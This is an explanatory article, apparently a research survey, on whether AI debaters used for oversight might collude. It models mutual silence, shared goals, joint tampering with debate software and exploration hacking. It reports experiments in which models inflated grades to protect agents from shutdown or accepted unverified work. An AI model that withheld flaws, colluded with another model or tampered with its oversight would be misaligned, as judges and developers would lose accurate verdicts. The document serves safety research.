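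If Alice says two thirds of the studies support the drug when most do not, at least a quarter of the studies she cites must be wrong, and Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of them. If she says 50 studies out of 99 support it, a single error would overturn the majority, so Bob objects to the whole argument. He would also object to the 1,000-step argument under any sensible limit, whether or not it contained a mistake.

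Bob's chance of catching a false answer shrinks with each added round, because the chances for each round multiply. With a limit of 4 and three rounds, his chance is at least 1 in 64 per debate, so about 190 debates on the same question give a 95% chance of catching it. In return, the guarantee is stronger than for prover-estimator debate. It holds for every question instead of on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that, for any given prover, some estimator can respond well. Li and colleagues argue that their kind of equilibrium is much easier to reach in training.

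They also prove that no other design can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Even with an honest Bob helping, a judge would need to check at least 800 steps of a 1,000-step all-or-nothing argument to reach the right verdict at least 90% of the time. Better debate rules alone therefore won't solve this problem. A solution would have to use some property of the argument, or of human judgement, that these proofs leave out.

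The new game also gives Bob fewer opportunities to collude with Alice. He doesn't need to know whether any of her claims are true, and in the mathematical version his part could be played by an ordinary computer program, which wouldn't collude. In debates in ordinary language, though, somebody has to work out how the conclusion depends on the evidence, and a model doing that job could understate how fragile the argument is.

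In both designs, the estimator or Bob may never name a flaw even when playing perfectly. To detect collusion, an evaluator should instead look for probabilities that the estimator has reason to think are wrong, or choices by Bob that are less random than they should be.

### Planting a flaw

In debates where a critic must name flaws, an evaluator can test whether the critic fails to find a flaw or withholds it by controlling what the critic is told. The evaluator starts with a sound argument and changes one step so that the answer becomes wrong. The critic then attacks this argument in two sets of debates, one with a private note identifying the false step and one without. The evaluator counts how often the critic names that step in each set, ignoring general complaints because trained critics often make those about every solution.

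The results might follow any of these patterns, with invented figures:

| Names the flaw with the note | Names it without the note | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | The critic finds flaws of this kind and reports them |
| 90% | 10% | It reports flaws it knows about but rarely finds them |
| 15% | 10% | It withholds the flaw, ignores the note, or expects the judge not to respond |
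| 15% | 85% | The note itself puts the critic off, perhaps because it looks like a trick |

When the critic stays silent despite the note, the evaluator should write out the objection and show it to the judge. If the judge's verdict doesn't change, raising the objection wouldn't have helped the critic win. If the verdict does change, the evaluator should question the critic about the step, outside the debate, to see whether it understood the note. A critic that understands the flaw and could win by naming it is either badly trained or pursuing another goal over winning.

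Some debates should include a note that wrongly labels a sound step as flawed. If the critic attacks that step as readily as a flawed one, it is repeating whatever it reads, and its 90% figure is weak evidence of how it treats flaws it discovers itself.

The second pattern in the table looks like inability, but a colluding critic could produce it on purpose. If the critic realises that the evaluator wrote the note, it knows the evaluator will notice if it stays silent. It can report the flaw in debates with such a note and keep withholding the flaws it finds on its own. The evaluator would then wrongly attribute the critic's deliberate silence to obfuscated arguments.

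Less obvious hints make this harder. If the argument claims that a large number has no factors in any of 1,000 ranges, the evaluator can include one of the factors in a note with other background facts, without mentioning the argument. A critic that is playing to win will use the factor to work out which range is wrong. The evaluator can also put notes in many ordinary debates, so that the critic can't recognize a test by its note. But if those debates count towards training, they reward the critic for using notes, and the test may then measure only that learned habit.

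## What the debaters may want outside the game

If a critic knows about a flaw and could win by naming it but stays quiet, it may be badly trained, or it may want something else more than it wants to win. The zero-sum proof does not cover the second possibility because it only adds up rewards, and choosing the rewards does not let a developer choose what the debaters come to want.

Reinforcement learning does not necessarily make a model want reward. A model might win debates out of habit or because it wants the judge's approval. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) presents an economic model of AI systems that separates reward from what a system wants. A system's payoff from an action is the designer's reward for it plus the system's own preference, which the designer doesn't know.

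Bergemann and colleagues allow "preference" to be shorthand for a coherent pattern of choices, which need not involve a feeling. On that reading, a debater has a payoff outside the game if it reliably gives up reward to bring about some other result.

### A payoff for mutual silence

In the expose-or-silent game, Alice knows the flaw in Bob's answer and Bob knows the flaw in hers. Suppose each also gains something worth v outside the game if the judge hears about neither flaw. If v is 0.3, a debater would give up to 0.3 of reward for that result.

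| | Bob stays silent | Bob exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays silent | v, v | −1, +1 |
| Alice exposes | +1, −1 | 0, 0 |

With v = 0.3, Alice still does better by exposing Bob's flaw, whatever he does. She gets 1 instead of 0.3 if he is silent, and 0 instead of −1 if he exposes hers. But both would now prefer mutual silence to mutual exposure, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement bonus in the reward code has the same effect, but an evaluator can find the bonus by reading the code.

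With v = 1.5, Alice does better to stay silent if Bob does, because the outside payoff of 1.5 is more than the reward of 1 for winning. If Bob exposes her flaw, she still does better to expose his. Mutual silence and mutual exposure are now both equilibria. The change comes at v = 1, where the two payoffs are equal. These figures are only illustrations, and nobody has measured v for a real debater.

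Above that point, Alice's choice depends on how likely she thinks Bob is to keep quiet. Silence is better for her if that probability is more than 1/v, which is two-thirds when v = 1.5 and 10% when v = 10.

If the debaters take turns, Alice may not have to guess what Bob will do. Suppose she speaks first, he speaks last, and v = 1.5. If she stays silent, Bob gets 1.5 by staying silent too and only 1 by exposing her flaw, so he stays silent. If she exposes his flaw, he exposes hers and both get 0. Alice can work this out in advance, so she stays silent, and neither needs a secret signal.

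When each debater can attack the other, collusion requires both to have a payoff outside the game. If Bob wants only to win, he will expose Alice's flaw, and she does best to expose his. When the roles are fixed, so that one debater proposes and the other criticizes, only the critic needs an outside payoff. Suppose the critic could move half of the judge's votes by naming an error. It will keep quiet if the judge's mistake is worth more to it than half of the votes, and the proposer will go along because it wants to win.

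The average rewards from self-play may not reveal any of this, but a new opponent whose only goal was to win would do better by exposing flaws the old opponent had left alone.

### Goals that only resemble winning

Training itself could give the debaters a payoff outside the game. Suppose the judge declares Alice the winner by pressing a button, which sends current down a wire to the computer that trains the debaters. If Bob wins, the judge doesn't press it and no current flows. The press and the current occur together or not at all in every training debate, so training cannot distinguish wanting one from wanting the other.

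Suppose Alice ends up wanting the button pressed, and Bob ends up wanting no current in the wire. Throughout training, current flows exactly when the button is pressed, so their goals are perfectly opposed. But if they can persuade the judge to cut the wire and then press the button, both get what they want, so neither has a reason to warn the judge.

The debaters would stay opposed if both cared about the button, or both about the current. But giving them the same kind of goal does not always keep them opposed. Suppose each wants as much voltage as possible in its own wire, and the judge rewards the winner with a one-volt pulse. They can compete only for that one volt in an ordinary debate, but outside it they could cooperate to persuade the judge to connect both wires to the mains.

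These examples are deliberately far-fetched, and there are two good replies to them. First, debaters are unlikely to end up by chance in a situation where someone cuts a wire, so at least one of them would have to steer towards it. Second, a capable system whose goal only resembles the intended one is dangerous with or without an opponent. A developer has to deal with that by limiting what the system can do, or by using a system too weak to cause such trouble. The developer shouldn't rely on the opposing debater to contain it, since the opponent may like the result too.

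Language models could have more ordinary outside payoffs. Before debate training, a model has learned to be agreeable, avoid some subjects and end conversations tidily. If both debaters slightly prefer an exchange that ends in agreement, v is above zero. Elasky and colleagues did find that untrained critics often endorsed wrong solutions. But the trained critics in other experiments attacked too much, so if they began with such a preference, the reward for winning outweighed it.

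### Tampering that lets both debaters win

Irving and colleagues describe a more drastic possibility, in which a misaligned Alice breaks into the software that runs the debate and changes it so that she and Bob both win forever. They point out that Bob could win by telling the judge what Alice is trying to do.

Whether he exposes her tampering or keeps quiet depends on how far ahead he looks. Suppose exposing her earns him +1 now and an average of 0 in later debates. Keeping quiet earns him 0 now and, if the tampering works, +1 in each of the next 1,000 debates. If he cares only about the current debate, he exposes her, since that earns him more now. If he cares about all the debates equally, he does better to keep quiet when the tampering has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of working.

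Irving and colleagues are uneasy about this defence. Developers are safer if the debaters stay honest throughout training, and also safer if debate can correct a sudden large betrayal. A system that has relied only on the debaters' honesty may not withstand a serious attempt at tampering. Irving and colleagues add that early attempts to manipulate the judge might be easy to spot, for example if one side suddenly starts winning every time, but that spotting them doesn't help if the first success frees the system from control.

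Joint tampering might also leave a trace in the rewards. If both debaters receive a win, their rewards add up to 2 instead of 0. An audit would reveal this unless the debaters had altered the records too.

*The "AI Debate" Debate*, an online post from 2020, raises a related worry that each debater, acting separately, has a reason to trick the human operator into running code that takes over, replaces the operator and settles the debate in that debater's favour. An opponent with the same plan does little to protect the operator. In the discussion under the post, its author compares the debaters to people shooting basketballs at one hoop from opposite sides. The balls may knock each other away for a time, but somebody will probably score.

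The post proposes shutting the judge in a sealed room and ending the debate when the judge leaves. The verdict would be final before anyone could run the code, so tampering could no longer win the debate. This should also discourage joint tampering by debaters that care only about the current verdict. But the room does not protect against a debater that wants to influence what people do after the debate ends.

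### A shared wish for the judge to be wrong

Debaters can have a reason to collude, without tampering with anything, if the judge's mistake benefits them both. This might happen if the question were whether to give AI systems like them more freedom. In Sornwanee's model, the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong, and the truth is slightly easier to argue for. Two debaters still answer truthfully, but three all lie. The theorem extends this pattern to larger groups, with even numbers of debaters answering truthfully and odd numbers lying.

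An example with two debaters shows what keeps them honest. The answer the judge chooses earns a credit of 1, and an error by the judge is worth w to each debater. If both lie, the judge errs and they share the credit, so each expects 0.5 + w. If only one lies, the judge sides with the honest debater, who gets 1, and the liar gets 0. If both are honest, each expects 0.5.

If the first debater has lied, the second gets 1 by telling the truth and 0.5 + w by joining the lie, so it tells the truth as long as w is below 0.5. The first can foresee this and does better by telling the truth as well.

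This is the expose-or-silent game with lying in place of silence. A win and a loss are 2 points apart in that game but 1 point apart here, so w = 0.5 here corresponds to v = 1 there. Above w = 0.5, the second debater would join a lie, which makes it worthwhile for the first to tell one, and both deceive the judge. Sornwanee's theorem requires w to be less than 1/n² for n debaters, which is 0.25 for two, well below that threshold.

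For larger groups, the proof works backwards from the last debater. With four debaters, a falsehood needs three supporters to win. If two of the first three have lied, the last one can lie too, which completes the majority and gives it a three-way share of the credit plus w, or 1/3 + w. If it tells the truth instead, the sides are even, the truth wins and it shares the credit with one other debater, receiving 1/2. It therefore prefers the truth unless w is above 1/6, which is a third of the threshold for two debaters. Adding another pair therefore lowers the w needed to make a debater prefer lying.

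How well the model applies to real debates depends on its other assumptions. The theorem does not cover the variations in the next table, but each takes only a few lines to work out. Unless otherwise stated, the debaters have only a slight preference for error, they answer in turn, and the debate is long enough for the truth's small advantage to matter.

| Change to the model | Two debaters | Three debaters |
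|---|---|---|
| None | Both truthful | All false |
| They answer at the same time | Both truthful | All truthful or all false |
| Every debater on the winning side gets full credit | Both false | All false |
| Evidence for the truth counts more than twice as much | Both truthful | All truthful |
| The wish for error is above 0.5 | Both false | All false |
| The judge favours the false answer and the debate is short | Both false | All false |

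The third row shows the effect of zero-sum rewards. When the debaters split a fixed amount of credit, the second debater gains by contradicting a lie, because it then gets all the credit instead of half. If every winner receives full credit, contradicting the lie earns it nothing extra, and even a slight preference for a wrong answer leads both to lie.

The result for three debaters is much less alarming when they answer at the same time. If the other two both tell the truth or both lie, the third does best to do the same. Universal honesty and universal lying are therefore both stable, and nothing in the model favours lying as strongly as taking turns does.

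A majority of debaters can also sway the judge in this model unusually easily, because the judge adds up the evidence for each side without accounting for why a debater chose to present it. Two liars therefore count for nearly twice as much as one honest opponent, who can win only if each piece of its evidence counts for more than two of theirs. But a human judge who understood that the passport would not arrive in time would reject Bali however many debaters recommended it.

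The last row is a problem even for two debaters. Suppose the judge starts out 90% sure of the false answer, and each piece of evidence for the truth counts 10% more than a piece for the falsehood. An honest debater then needs 22 rounds to win the judge over. In a shorter debate, a debater who contradicted a lie would lose, so both debaters lie. The experiments with trained debaters used far fewer turns, though a real judge may change sides after a single good objection.

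### Whether capable AIs would collude regardless

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superhuman AI, doubt that any arrangement of rival AIs would prevent collusion. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the book's website, says, "If the AIs get smart enough to matter, they likely collude."

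The page compares such a scheme to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The sociopaths begin in warring factions, and the children use a chest of treasure to pay anyone who informs on a plot. This works until the sociopaths are able to take the chest. Misaligned AIs would have even more at stake if people were using them to work out how to build a superintelligence that shares human values, because they would never get another chance once that work succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that current models can pass each other hidden messages, even when developers trained them separately.

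They claim that v grows as AI systems become more capable, while the prize for winning a debate stays at 1. If v is 100, Alice will keep quiet even if she thinks there is only a 2% chance that Bob will do the same. This reasoning is sound if v is that large and both debaters receive it. But the comparison starts with sociopaths, who already have strong aims of their own, and the dispute is about whether debate training produces such debaters. The factions would also have to divide the treasure afterwards. If Alice and Bob want incompatible things and neither trusts the other to share, silence may be worth little to one of them.

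Bergemann and colleagues point out that developers, unlike the children, can increase rewards freely and without limit, because reward is only a number. In principle, a developer could set the rewards to cancel whatever each system privately gains. With v = 1.5, taking 1.5 from both debaters whenever they both hide a flaw would restore the original game.

To do that, however, the developer would have to know when both debaters were hiding a flaw, and a developer who knew that would hardly need the debate. Bergemann and colleagues suggest learning each system's preferences by having the systems report on one another and scoring the reports. They present this method as a theoretical benchmark, and it works only if the systems hold distinct beliefs about each other. A larger reward would also influence only a debater that cares about reward.

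Defenders of debate also object that fears of collusion treat training as if it were a person who could strike a bargain. In a prisoner's dilemma, training that reinforces each choice according to its immediate reward produces defection. The same happens here even when v is above 1, because the algorithm uses only the recorded rewards. If Alice occasionally exposes Bob's flaw, training reinforces the exposure, regardless of what she would have preferred.

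Supporters of the objection accept that it has limits. Rewarding a debater for results across many debates could teach it to cooperate, so developers would have to avoid that. A model might also develop its own goals and collude to pursue them. Supporters grant that this would be dangerous, but say developers should address it with general methods of preventing such goals rather than by changing debate.

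The two sides therefore disagree more about the debaters than about the game. Both accept that a model with strong goals of its own might collude, but they disagree about whether such a model is likely to emerge and whether ordinary training would correct it. For its collusion to survive training, the model would have to either avoid exposing its opponent's flaws almost every time, which amounts to exploration hacking, or compete normally in training and collude only later, when more was at stake.

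For current models, the objection about bargaining is better supported, since the critics trained so far have competed too fiercely. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with much more capable systems, which might notice that an occasional exposure would change them and avoid ever producing one. Nobody has trained debaters of that kind, so the current evidence does little to settle the question.

### Experiments on models that protect each other

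No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to show a model giving up reward during training to help another model. Several come close, but in each, either the model was not being trained or it gave up no reward.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a 2026 replication of work by Potter and colleagues, offers the most suggestive evidence. Models had tasks such as grading another AI agent's work, knowing that a low grade would lead to the agent's shutdown. Some inflated the grade or broke their instructions in other ways to protect the agent, and they generally did so more often if they had worked well with it before. A critic that withheld objections to protect a proposer would be doing something similar.

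But when the replication team replaced the agent with a human employee who might lose their job, the models protected the human about as much. That looks more like general leniency than loyalty among AI systems. The models also lost no reward by being lenient, whereas a critic loses votes if it spares a proposer. The proposer risks a lower reward rather than a shutdown.

In other experiments, two agents check each other's work and earn reward for their verdicts. *PROVE* (2026) explains why agents in one such game accept work without the evidence the rules require. A correct verdict earns 10 points, and the model completes 86–87% of its tasks correctly. Accepting everything therefore earns about 8.7 points per verdict, compared with about 1.3 for rejecting everything. The agents break the rule together, but they gain reward by doing so.

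Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested what happens when that incentive disappears. Agents were allowed to accept a partner's work only after seeing the complete log, but the channel between them was too narrow to send one. Once a pair had begun accepting each other's work anyway, Cahyono told both agents that rewards had stopped. They kept doing so in 56% of later rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

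In another version, rewards continued but each improper acceptance carried a 10-point penalty, so accepting could never earn more than rejecting. Even when a message explained the violation, the Gemini and DeepSeek pairs kept accepting improperly in more than 80% of rounds, though GPT-6-Luna's rate fell to 19%. This result comes closest to showing agents giving up reward to keep a pact.

The rest of the experiment makes loyalty an unlikely explanation. When Cahyono replaced one partner with a fresh copy and stopped the rewards, the remaining agent still accepted the newcomer's unverified work in 56–99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the channel could carry complete logs, agents that had been colluding rejected faulty work in all but 2 of 135 cases. Wiping both agents' memories ended the behaviour entirely. The agents seem to have learned from their own records that a summary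 was good enough, and applied this to any partner.

Cahyono had the models read about their earlier rounds instead of training them, but the experiment still shows that a habit formed under one set of rewards can outlast them and look like a preference for helping a partner. Debaters might bring a similar habit from an earlier stage of training that rewarded agreement. Debate training should gradually remove the habit, as long as the debaters sometimes break it and earn more reward when they do.

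Other work gives little reason to expect AI systems to side with each other merely because they are AI systems. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) gave agents arbitrary group labels and had them share points. A label alone did little once agents had to give something up to favour their group. They favoured it mostly because they had seen its members favour each other. That would be a concern if debaters could remember a long run of mutual silence.

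Models also differ in how much they will sacrifice for others. In the simulated society of *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and several DeepSeek models pursued the collective good even when it left them worse off, while o3-mini and others put their own interests first by default. An altruistic debater might still be a good opponent, because it may want to help the judge too.

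### Testing for an outside payoff

Buhl and colleagues point out that scheming is hard to define precisely, but that a developer needs only evidence that the model is not giving up substantial reward. If a debater takes nearly every chance to win, its other goals have little effect on whether it exposes flaws, so an evaluator does not have to guess what they are.

The evaluator can look for lost reward where an outside payoff is most likely. One way is to plant the same coding error in two programs, one that forecasts the weather and one that monitors AI systems for misconduct. The evaluator first checks that the critic can identify the error in both programs when asked outside the debate. The next step is to measure how many of the judge's votes the critic would gain by naming it, and how often it does so. Repeating this with errors of different importance might give results like these invented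 ones:

| Share of votes gained by naming the error | Named in the weather program | Named in the monitoring program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 85% | 25% |
| 0.6 | 95% | 94% |

This critic gives up 0.3 of the votes to stay silent about the monitoring program, but not 0.6, so its outside payoff is probably between the two. The weather program is needed for comparison, because a critic may overlook small gains on any subject if its training ended too soon.

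A gap between the columns does not prove that the critic wants monitoring to fail, because caution about security topics learned in earlier training could produce the same silence. The developer would have to deal with the silence either way, but more debate training on such programs is more likely to fix it if the cause is caution than if the critic is protecting a goal.

The absence of a gap is harder to rely on. A critic that realises the monitoring program is fictional has nothing to gain by protecting it, and may behave differently when the program is real. The evaluator may also have chosen the wrong subject to test. And Holland and colleagues show that a debater can serve a hidden objective, without losing any votes, by choosing among arguments that would all lead to the same verdict.

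## When one model plays both sides

In most debate training, the two debaters are one model under two prompts, so they probably share any goals they have outside the game. Such a model may seem to have nothing to gain by winning, since it also loses every debate. It might also argue less forcefully against an opponent it recognizes as its copy.

### How the winning side gets the credit

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Each model played both sides using the same weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. After each game, the training algorithm made the winner's moves more likely in the same situations, and the loser's moves less likely.

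Suppose Alice exposes the flaw in Bob's answer and Bob says nothing about the flaw in hers. Alice's statements get a credit of +1 and Bob's get −1. Both credits update the same weights, making the model more likely to expose flaws and less likely to stay silent about them.

When the algorithm adjusts Alice's statements, it treats Bob's as part of her situation, like the question, so it moves her towards the best reply to that opponent, not towards what would be best for the pair. Suppose the model takes 10% of its chances to expose a flaw, whichever side it plays. Against such an opponent, exposing a flaw earns 0.9 on average and staying silent earns −0.1. If the model takes 90% of its chances, exposing earns 0.1 and silence earns −0.9. The model's average reward is 0 in both cases, but exposing is always one point better than silence, so training keeps making it more common.

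Training one model in both roles would fail if the code credited each role with the game's total reward. The total is +1 − 1 = 0 whether or not anyone exposes a flaw, so the model would have nothing to learn from. If the total could vary, for example through an agreement bonus, the copies would learn to raise it together. Liao and colleagues deliberately gave each player the sum of both scores in a cooperative version of their bargaining game, and self-play raised GPT-3.5's average score from 0.7 to 12.1.

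Scoring a single answer for both players is a less obvious mistake with the same effect. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) consider a model that writes both players' strategies in one answer. If the code scores that answer once for each player, say as 0.6 and −0.6, and compares all the scores in one group, the two updates to the weights cancel exactly. Nie and colleagues note that this doesn't happen when separate copies play the two roles. In a debate, Alice's objection and Bob's reply are different texts, and each is scored only on its own side's result.

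Comparing each debater's results only with results from the same role also helps. Suppose proposers average 0.7 and critics 0.3, and a critic gets 0.4 when it names an error and 0.2 when it doesn't. Both of the critic's results are below the overall average of 0.5. Measured against the critics' own average, naming the error scores +0.1 and not naming it scores −0.1.

Subtracting a single overall average from the critic's reward leaves the expected direction of learning unchanged, provided the average doesn't depend on what the critic did. *GameSmith* (2026) relies on this fact. In that case, *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) goes too far in describing learning from such an average as biased. The critic would still learn to name errors, because silence scores further below 0.5. But the signal becomes noisier, and a batch that happened to contain mostly good critiques could teach the critic to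 write fewer of them.

Without separate averages for each role, Liu and colleagues' model almost stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With separate averages, it kept reasoning and its score rose from 40% to 47%. A debater that had stopped reasoning would miss many flaws, and an evaluator could easily mistake its failure to point them out for collusion.

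### What a debater might infer about its copy

Philosophers have long disagreed about how to play a prisoner's dilemma against an identical twin. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), each twin gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. An agent who takes her twin's choice as fixed will defect, since her own choice cannot affect it, but one who thinks they both follow the same reasoning will cooperate, since she expects them to get either $1,000,000 each or $1,000 each. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) lists several theories of rational choice on which an agent should take this link between the twins' choices into account.

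The same disagreement matters in the expose-or-silent game, where v is the value a debater gets outside the game from mutual silence. A debater that takes its copy's choice as fixed exposes the flaw unless v exceeds 1. A debater that assumes its copy will choose whatever it chooses compares only mutual silence, worth v, with mutual exposure, worth 0. It is indifferent at v = 0 and favours silence at any positive v, even 0.01.

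A debater might also think the link is strong but imperfect. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, describe this with b, the probability that the other player would change its choice along with yours. Suppose both debaters are silent and Alice considers exposing Bob. With probability b he exposes her too and she gets 0. Otherwise he stays silent and she gets 1. Exposing him is therefore worth 1 − b to her on average, so she stays silent if v > 1 − b.

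If both debaters currently expose flaws, silence is riskier for Alice. She gets v if Bob also falls silent, which has probability b, and −1 otherwise. She switches to silence only if b × v is larger than 1 − b.

| Strength of the link, b | Silence continues if v is above | Silence replaces exposure if v is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No value is high enough |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
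| 1 | 0 | 0 |

With fixed roles, the critic's opponent is a copy of the same model, but as proposer it has no matching choice. To collude, the model would have to consider all its debates together. Suppose naming an error cuts the proposer's share of the votes from 0.75 to 0.25. A model that always names errors gets 0.75 as critic and 0.25 as proposer, while one that never does gets 0.25 as critic and 0.75 as proposer. If it plays both roles equally often, it averages 0.5 either way, so a small outside payoff could again decide whether it names errors.

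This reasoning is harder to sustain when the debaters take turns. If Bob speaks last and has seen Alice keep quiet, her choice no longer depends on his. He compares a payoff of 1 for exposing her with v for staying silent, as he would against a different model. To stay silent when v is small, he would have to follow the plan he would have wanted both copies to adopt before the debate began.

This reasoning can produce lasting collusion only if the model keeps using it throughout training, even though training rewards exposing flaws. The copies don't always act alike, because each draws its responses with some randomness. If each independently exposes a flaw 5% of the time, exactly one of them does so in 9.5% of debates. That copy gets +1 and the silent one gets −1, so training favours whatever reasoning led to the exposure. Collusion can survive training if exposures are extremely rare, either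 by chance or because the model deliberately avoids them (exploration hacking).

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) argues that the decision theory a reinforcement learner acquires depends on how its algorithm makes updates. If each update holds the opponent's words fixed, training should favour debaters that treat their copy's choice as fixed. But a model may already have other views from earlier training. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Anthropic in which more capable models expressed more sympathy for evidential decision theory, which counts one's own choice as evidence about a copy's. That evaluation doesn't show how such a model would act after thousands of rewarded debates.

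### Programs that learn to cooperate with themselves

A learner can learn to cooperate with a copy of itself without reasoning about copies. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) proves this for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Both players used the same table and remembered only the previous round.

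In the simplest version of the proof, the players never experiment. They see the same history and read the same table of estimates, so they always make the same choice, and the learner never finds out what it would gain by defecting against a copy that cooperates. Both players begin by defecting every time. Because the initial estimates are optimistic, defecting earns less than expected, and its estimate falls until cooperating looks better. Both players then switch at once. For a while they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Then the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls too, and they settle into cooperating.

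The final strategy, called Pavlov, is to cooperate if both players made the same choice last time and defect otherwise. Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to learners that sometimes explore, and saw similar behaviour in experiments with neural networks. So self-play does not always break up cooperation.

The result also requires players to care enough about future rounds. The weight they put on the next round, relative to the current one, must exceed the immediate gain from betrayal divided by the gain from mutual cooperation rather than mutual defection. If silence counts as cooperation in the expose-or-silent game, and the recorded rewards include the agreement bonus v, that ratio is (1 − v)/v. The weight is always below 1, so Pavlov would need a bonus above 0.5. A bonus of 0.2 gives a ratio of 4, which is far too high. With zero-sum rewards, v is 0, so cooperation brings no gain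 and no weight is large enough.

### Language models facing their copies

Language models sometimes cooperate because they are told the other player resembles them. Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma along with a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other player was. Eight of the nine defected almost every time when the prompt didn't mention similarity. Six models went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but not at all at 100%.

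In their written reasoning, the models mostly discussed their own payoff, and as the scores rose, they argued more often that similar players would choose alike. Each result rests on only ten samples, but the change in six models is too large to be chance. Gemini and Claude responded even to scores made of random noise. A debater might likewise need only a passing remark in its prompt to believe that its opponent is a copy.

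Cooperation between copies can also have a much simpler cause, such as the names of the moves. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models play their own copies for 50 rounds. The three larger models always cooperated when they had to name a move without reasoning first. When Llama-3-70B reasoned step by step, it defected almost every time. The models also didn't settle into cooperation in games that used neutral labels instead of "Cooperate" and "Defect".

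Wording cannot explain all the differences in cooperation, though. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, used neutral labels and still found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The study's 25 models differed much less in how they competed, all scoring between 0.28 and 0.38 on a measure of competitiveness. A model that readily cooperates for mutual benefit may therefore compete about as hard as any other when no mutual benefit is available.

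Telling a model that it faces itself can even make it less generous. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had models divide ten points per round between themselves and a shared pot. With both players instructed to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o contributed about 2.3 points less per round when told that its partner was GPT-4o, though the partner was actually Claude Sonnet 4. Most such effects shrank to less than a point after they reworded the prompts and stopped asking for reasoning.

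These results don't carry over directly to debate because nearly all of them come from games in which both players benefit from cooperating. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) argues that an agent that correctly predicts its copy should cooperate because it earns more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection. In a symmetric zero-sum game, each copy gets 0 whenever both use the same strategy, so they gain nothing by both staying silent. The experiments are evidence that some models link a copy's choice to their own, but they don't show whether debaters have a payoff from outside the debate that would make this link lead to silence.

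Lekeas and Stamatopoulos included one zero-sum game, matching pennies. One player wins if both show the same side of a coin, and the other wins if the sides differ. The larger models showed each side about half the time, as optimal play requires, but mostly by alternating, which is easy to predict. In some runs where the models always chose their most likely move, one copy won every round and the other never adapted. The losing copy had no apparent reason to lose on purpose, so it probably just played badly, as an untrained critic might when it misses an easy objection.

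### What sharing weights buys and what it costs

Debaters that share weights stay equally capable as they improve. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with games, a model trained against a fixed Gemini opponent learned to beat it 62.5% of the time, but its reasoning improved less than that of a model trained by self-play, whose opponent kept getting better.

The debater who speaks last may have an advantage even when both debaters are equally able. Irving and colleagues suggest running two debates, with the speaking order reversed in the second, or giving one side extra points, as is done in Go for the player who moves second.

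Copies also tend to make the same predictions about the judge, so deals based on conflicting predictions are less likely. Sharing goals can make collusion less or more likely, depending on the goal. If each copy wants to win, their goals are opposed, and a mismatch like the one between the button and the wire is unlikely. But if the model wants a monitoring program to fail, both copies want that outcome, which gives them the outside payoff that collusion needs.

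Sharing weights makes another safeguard possible. Irving and colleagues propose giving each debater access to the other's activations, the numbers its network computed on earlier turns. They write that this would "make intentional lies trivial to discover if not to refute". Training should treat these activations as fixed inputs, so that Alice doesn't learn to adjust hers to manipulate Bob.

Access to an opponent's activations would help a debater that is trying to win, because it could find out what the opponent was hiding. But access alone would not give a debater a reason to tell the judge, and it might make collusion easier. At v = 1.5, Alice's silence depends on how confident she is that Bob will keep quiet, and seeing his activations might make her almost certain. A developer who tries this should check that debaters use what they learn to expose each other.

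The most ordinary problem with using one model as both proposer and critic is that both copies have the same blind spots. Suppose a model overlooks a certain kind of error in 20% of cases. If an unrelated critic overlooks it equally often but independently, both miss it in 4% of cases, compared with 20% if the critic always misses what the proposer misses. The rate for real copies falls somewhere in between, since the critic has a different prompt and reads a finished solution. Shared blind spots may partly explain why the untrained critics in Elasky and colleagues' study, which were copies of the proposer, so often endorsed wrong solutions.

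### Pairing debaters from separate training runs

An evaluator can look for both shared blind spots and leniency towards copies by training two models separately and letting each one's critic face both proposers. Each critic should get the same set of wrong solutions from each proposer, and the evaluator counts how often it names the actual error. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

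| | Errors named in proposer A's solutions | Errors named in proposer B's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 50% | 70% |
| Critic B | 72% | 52% |

Each critic names a share of errors about 20 percentage points lower when it faces its own copy. If A's errors were harder to find, both critics would do worse on A's solutions. If critic A were weaker, it would do worse on both sets. With 200 solutions in each of the four combinations, a 20-point gap is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

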